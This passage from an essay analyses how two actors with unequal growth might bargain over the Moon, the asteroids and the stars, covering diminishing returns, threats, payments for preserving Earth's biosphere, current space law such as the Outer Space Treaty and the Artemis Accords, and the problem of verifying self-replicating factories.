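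The agreement he describes would suit B, which is also slow for a reason unrelated to its competence. But it might come too late. Actors will compete for the Moon's ice, the asteroids and the Sun's energy before they launch anything at other stars, so B could lose most of its share to first-come rights even if everyone abandoned those rights before leaving the solar system. Rules written now, however, may suit the future poorly. Moorhouse (2022), in *Space governance*, lists premature lock-in among the things to avoid, and AI may make early work on such rules obsolete.

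### Diminishing returns and threats

The examples so far assume that each extra star is worth as much as the last. Suppose instead that actors have diminishing returns, with every doubling of an actor's share worth the same to it, so that going from 10% to 20% matters as much as going from 40% to 80%. In the example with no-deal outcomes of 60% and 10%, Nash's solution then gives B 23% instead of 25%. B gets 22% if only B has diminishing returns and 26% if only A does. An actor with diminishing returns has less reason to hold out for more and less reason to risk what it has in a war. Diminishing returns therefore make a deal easier to reach, even when they make its terms slightly worse for B.

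Threats can change the terms much more. In Nash's formula, each side's share depends only on the difference between a and b, so a threat raises a side's share if carrying it out would hurt the other side more. Suppose B could fight in a way that reduced A's no-deal outcome from 60% to 40% and its own from 10% to 5%. B's share under a deal would rise from 25% to 32.5%. But B would lose five percentage points by carrying out the threat, so A may not believe that B would do it.

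In an extreme case on Christiano's list of ways the strategy-stealing assumption could fail, agents with 1% of the resources threaten to destroy the world unless they get half. The agents with the other 99% cannot copy the threat because they care about the world. Christiano had no strong view on how serious this problem is. Finnveden pointed out in *Categorising the ways that the strategy-stealing assumption can fail* that Taylor's theorem requires a contest in which one side's loss is the other's gain, and threats to destroy value break that condition. B is more exposed than A because A can threaten Earth, so a promise not to make such threats may be worth more to B than a few percentage points of territory.

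### Removing the handicap or paying for it

The most direct remedy is a limit on the use of Earth's resources that binds both actors. It stops the size ratio from falling further but does not restore what B has already lost. If A joined after two years, B would keep about 47%. A would be giving up the lead it expected to gain, so it would want something in return.

B could offer to fix the shares from the start at 59% for A and 41% for itself if A also spares Earth. A would then get the share it expected anyway, and if no third party were racing them, it would lose only about one part in 10 billion of the reachable universe to the half-year delay. B could make up for that loss with a tiny extra concession. B would still give up nearly nine percentage points for its principles, but it would get a living Earth in return, which restraint alone might not achieve.

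Others could pay B for preserving the biosphere. In the running example, A could keep the two equal by giving B about 3.5% of its industry each year, or 5% of what A would otherwise add. After five years each would have 26.9 units. If A waited until the end, it would have to hand over 4.7 units, or 15% of its industry. A could spare this much, but it has no reason to pay unless it also values the biosphere or gets something else in return. B would also have a reason to exaggerate its sacrifice, since nobody can observe how fast it would have grown without its limit. For example, it could demand payment for preserving a swamp it never meant to build on.

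Christiano suggested that a majority could tax savers to take back the advantage of actors who invest more in the far future. This doesn't fit B's case well, because B may save as much as A and still grow more slowly, so a tax on savings would fall on both. A tax on industry that destroys protected land would fall only on A. If it cut A's growth rate by 10%, the ratio would stay at 1, but it would require an authority with the power to tax A.

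Christiano points out that a majority need not copy a minority's unscrupulous methods, because it can stop the minority from using them. Neither A nor B is a majority at the outset, so any third party that sided with B would give their side the majority. B should therefore look for allies early, before A has pulled ahead. A can look for allies too, and third parties that want cheap goods more than rainforests may prefer A.

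### What the law settles

Current law contains parts of several of these rules. Article II of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to appropriate the Moon or any other celestial body, whether by claiming sovereignty, by using or occupying it, or by any other means. The United States, Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have nevertheless passed laws that let companies own the resources they extract. Under these laws, a company can own a ton of lunar ice but not the crater it came from. Russia has criticized this approach.

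The Artemis Accords, a set of principles led by the United States, support the same approach. *Serbia, Mauritius Bring Artemis Accords to 70* lists space resources and the "deconfliction" of activities among the ten principles, and says the accords apply only to governments' civil activities, which excludes companies and national security. According to NASA, the US space agency, nearly two-thirds of the countries that signed the Outer Space Treaty had also signed the accords by September 2026, and Vietnam has since become the 78th signatory. Russia and China had not signed as of May, according to Tech Times' *Artemis Accords Update* (2026).

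The Moon Agreement of 1979 comes closer to a rule for sharing. It describes the resources of the Moon and the solar system's other bodies as the common heritage of mankind. Its members agree to set up a system to share the benefits fairly when mining is about to become feasible. Fewer than 20 countries belong to it, and the United States, Russia and China are not among them.

A United Nations working group is now trying to write principles that more countries would accept. It began with the *Initial draft set of recommended principles for space resource activities* (2025). Open Lunar Foundation's *UNCOPUOS Legal Subcommittee 2025 Updates* (2025) reports that delegates were still debating how to share benefits, what role private actors should have and how to license them. Delegates widely supported protecting the environment and future generations in principle, but had not broadly agreed on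 how to do it. In the *Updated Initial draft set of recommended principles WG SRA*, published by the UN's space office (UNOOSA), the chair and vice-chair then separated the concepts on which the group broadly agreed from possible additions.

The group was still working in April 2026. Its chair said at the United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session* that countries would receive a consolidated draft by early September and that the group hoped to reach consensus by 2027. Even if it did, the result would only be a set of recommendations.

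The distinction between owning a place and owning what one takes from it makes sense for a small mine, but a self-replicating factory could turn an entire asteroid into machines. Its owner would then possess the whole asteroid without having claimed it. At a large enough scale, a right to extract resources therefore lets whoever arrives first take them all.

The treaty does not limit how much sunlight an actor may collect, and it does not clearly forbid shading a rival's collectors. It gives a country jurisdiction over the objects it launches and registers, but the copies a factory makes of itself in space are never launched, so it is less clear which country is responsible for them. Any country can leave the treaty a year after giving notice, and industry that doubled every month would grow about 4,000-fold in that year.

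### Whether anyone can enforce a division

An agreement that gives B half is of little use if A can break it once A is stronger. In the running example, A could expect 59% from a peaceful race, so it will keep to an equal division only if fighting, lost trade or punishment by others would take away at least 15% of that share. If a head start would let A take 98.5%, the loss must be about half. Even an actor that would rather not fight might demand new terms as its position improved. The agreement is therefore safest while B can still punish a breach, which is another reason for B not to fall too far behind.

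Proposals for a world body to hand out rights do not solve this problem by themselves. *Space Resources, Common Property, and the Collective Action Problem* argues that they describe how such a body should work but not how rival nations would come to create it. New America's *Someday We'll Have to Deal With Squatters in Space* discusses an authority for the Moon like the one that controls deep-sea mining, but doubts that international rules would stop a well-supplied group of determined settlers. It also describes a licensing plan under which the United States would recognize a base, but not the ground beneath it, as private property. The United States could revoke the licences of bad actors, but this would have little effect on a factory that needed nothing from Earth.

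B also has to know whether A is cheating. Under the Outer Space Treaty, countries agree to report the nature, location and results of their activities as far as feasible and practicable, which leaves them a good deal of discretion. The International Institute of Space Law (2026) submitted an expert report on this duty to the UN.

Self-replication makes inspection harder. A hidden factory that doubles every month grows 64-fold between inspections six months apart, while one that doubles every seven months grows less than twofold. A full Dyson swarm would be impossible to miss, but a first factory using 2.7 gigawatts would give off only about as much heat as a three-kilometre asteroid absorbs from sunlight at twice Earth's distance from the Sun. The asteroid belt contains many thousands of asteroids that size. Inspectors would do better to watch launches from Earth, because there are few launch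 sites and every rocket is visible.

Shared ships might reduce the need for trust. Christiano told the commenter he thought it would be very easy to buy a slice of every ship, or to put a trusted delegate on board. If every probe carried representatives of both A and B, with control divided as the treaty required, neither side would gain by reaching a star first. They would still have to check that the machines would follow the agreed division after landing. The commenter raised a similar doubt about ships that wait for instructions from home, because rivals might be unable to verify how another side's ship would respond to a message.

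If defence is dominant, B has to rely on the treaty only until its settlements can protect themselves, though for distant galaxies that could take a very long time. A could secretly launch a second wave at the galaxies promised to B, and on such long journeys even slightly faster probes could overtake B's. B would therefore need to monitor A's launches for as long as A could still build a faster probe.
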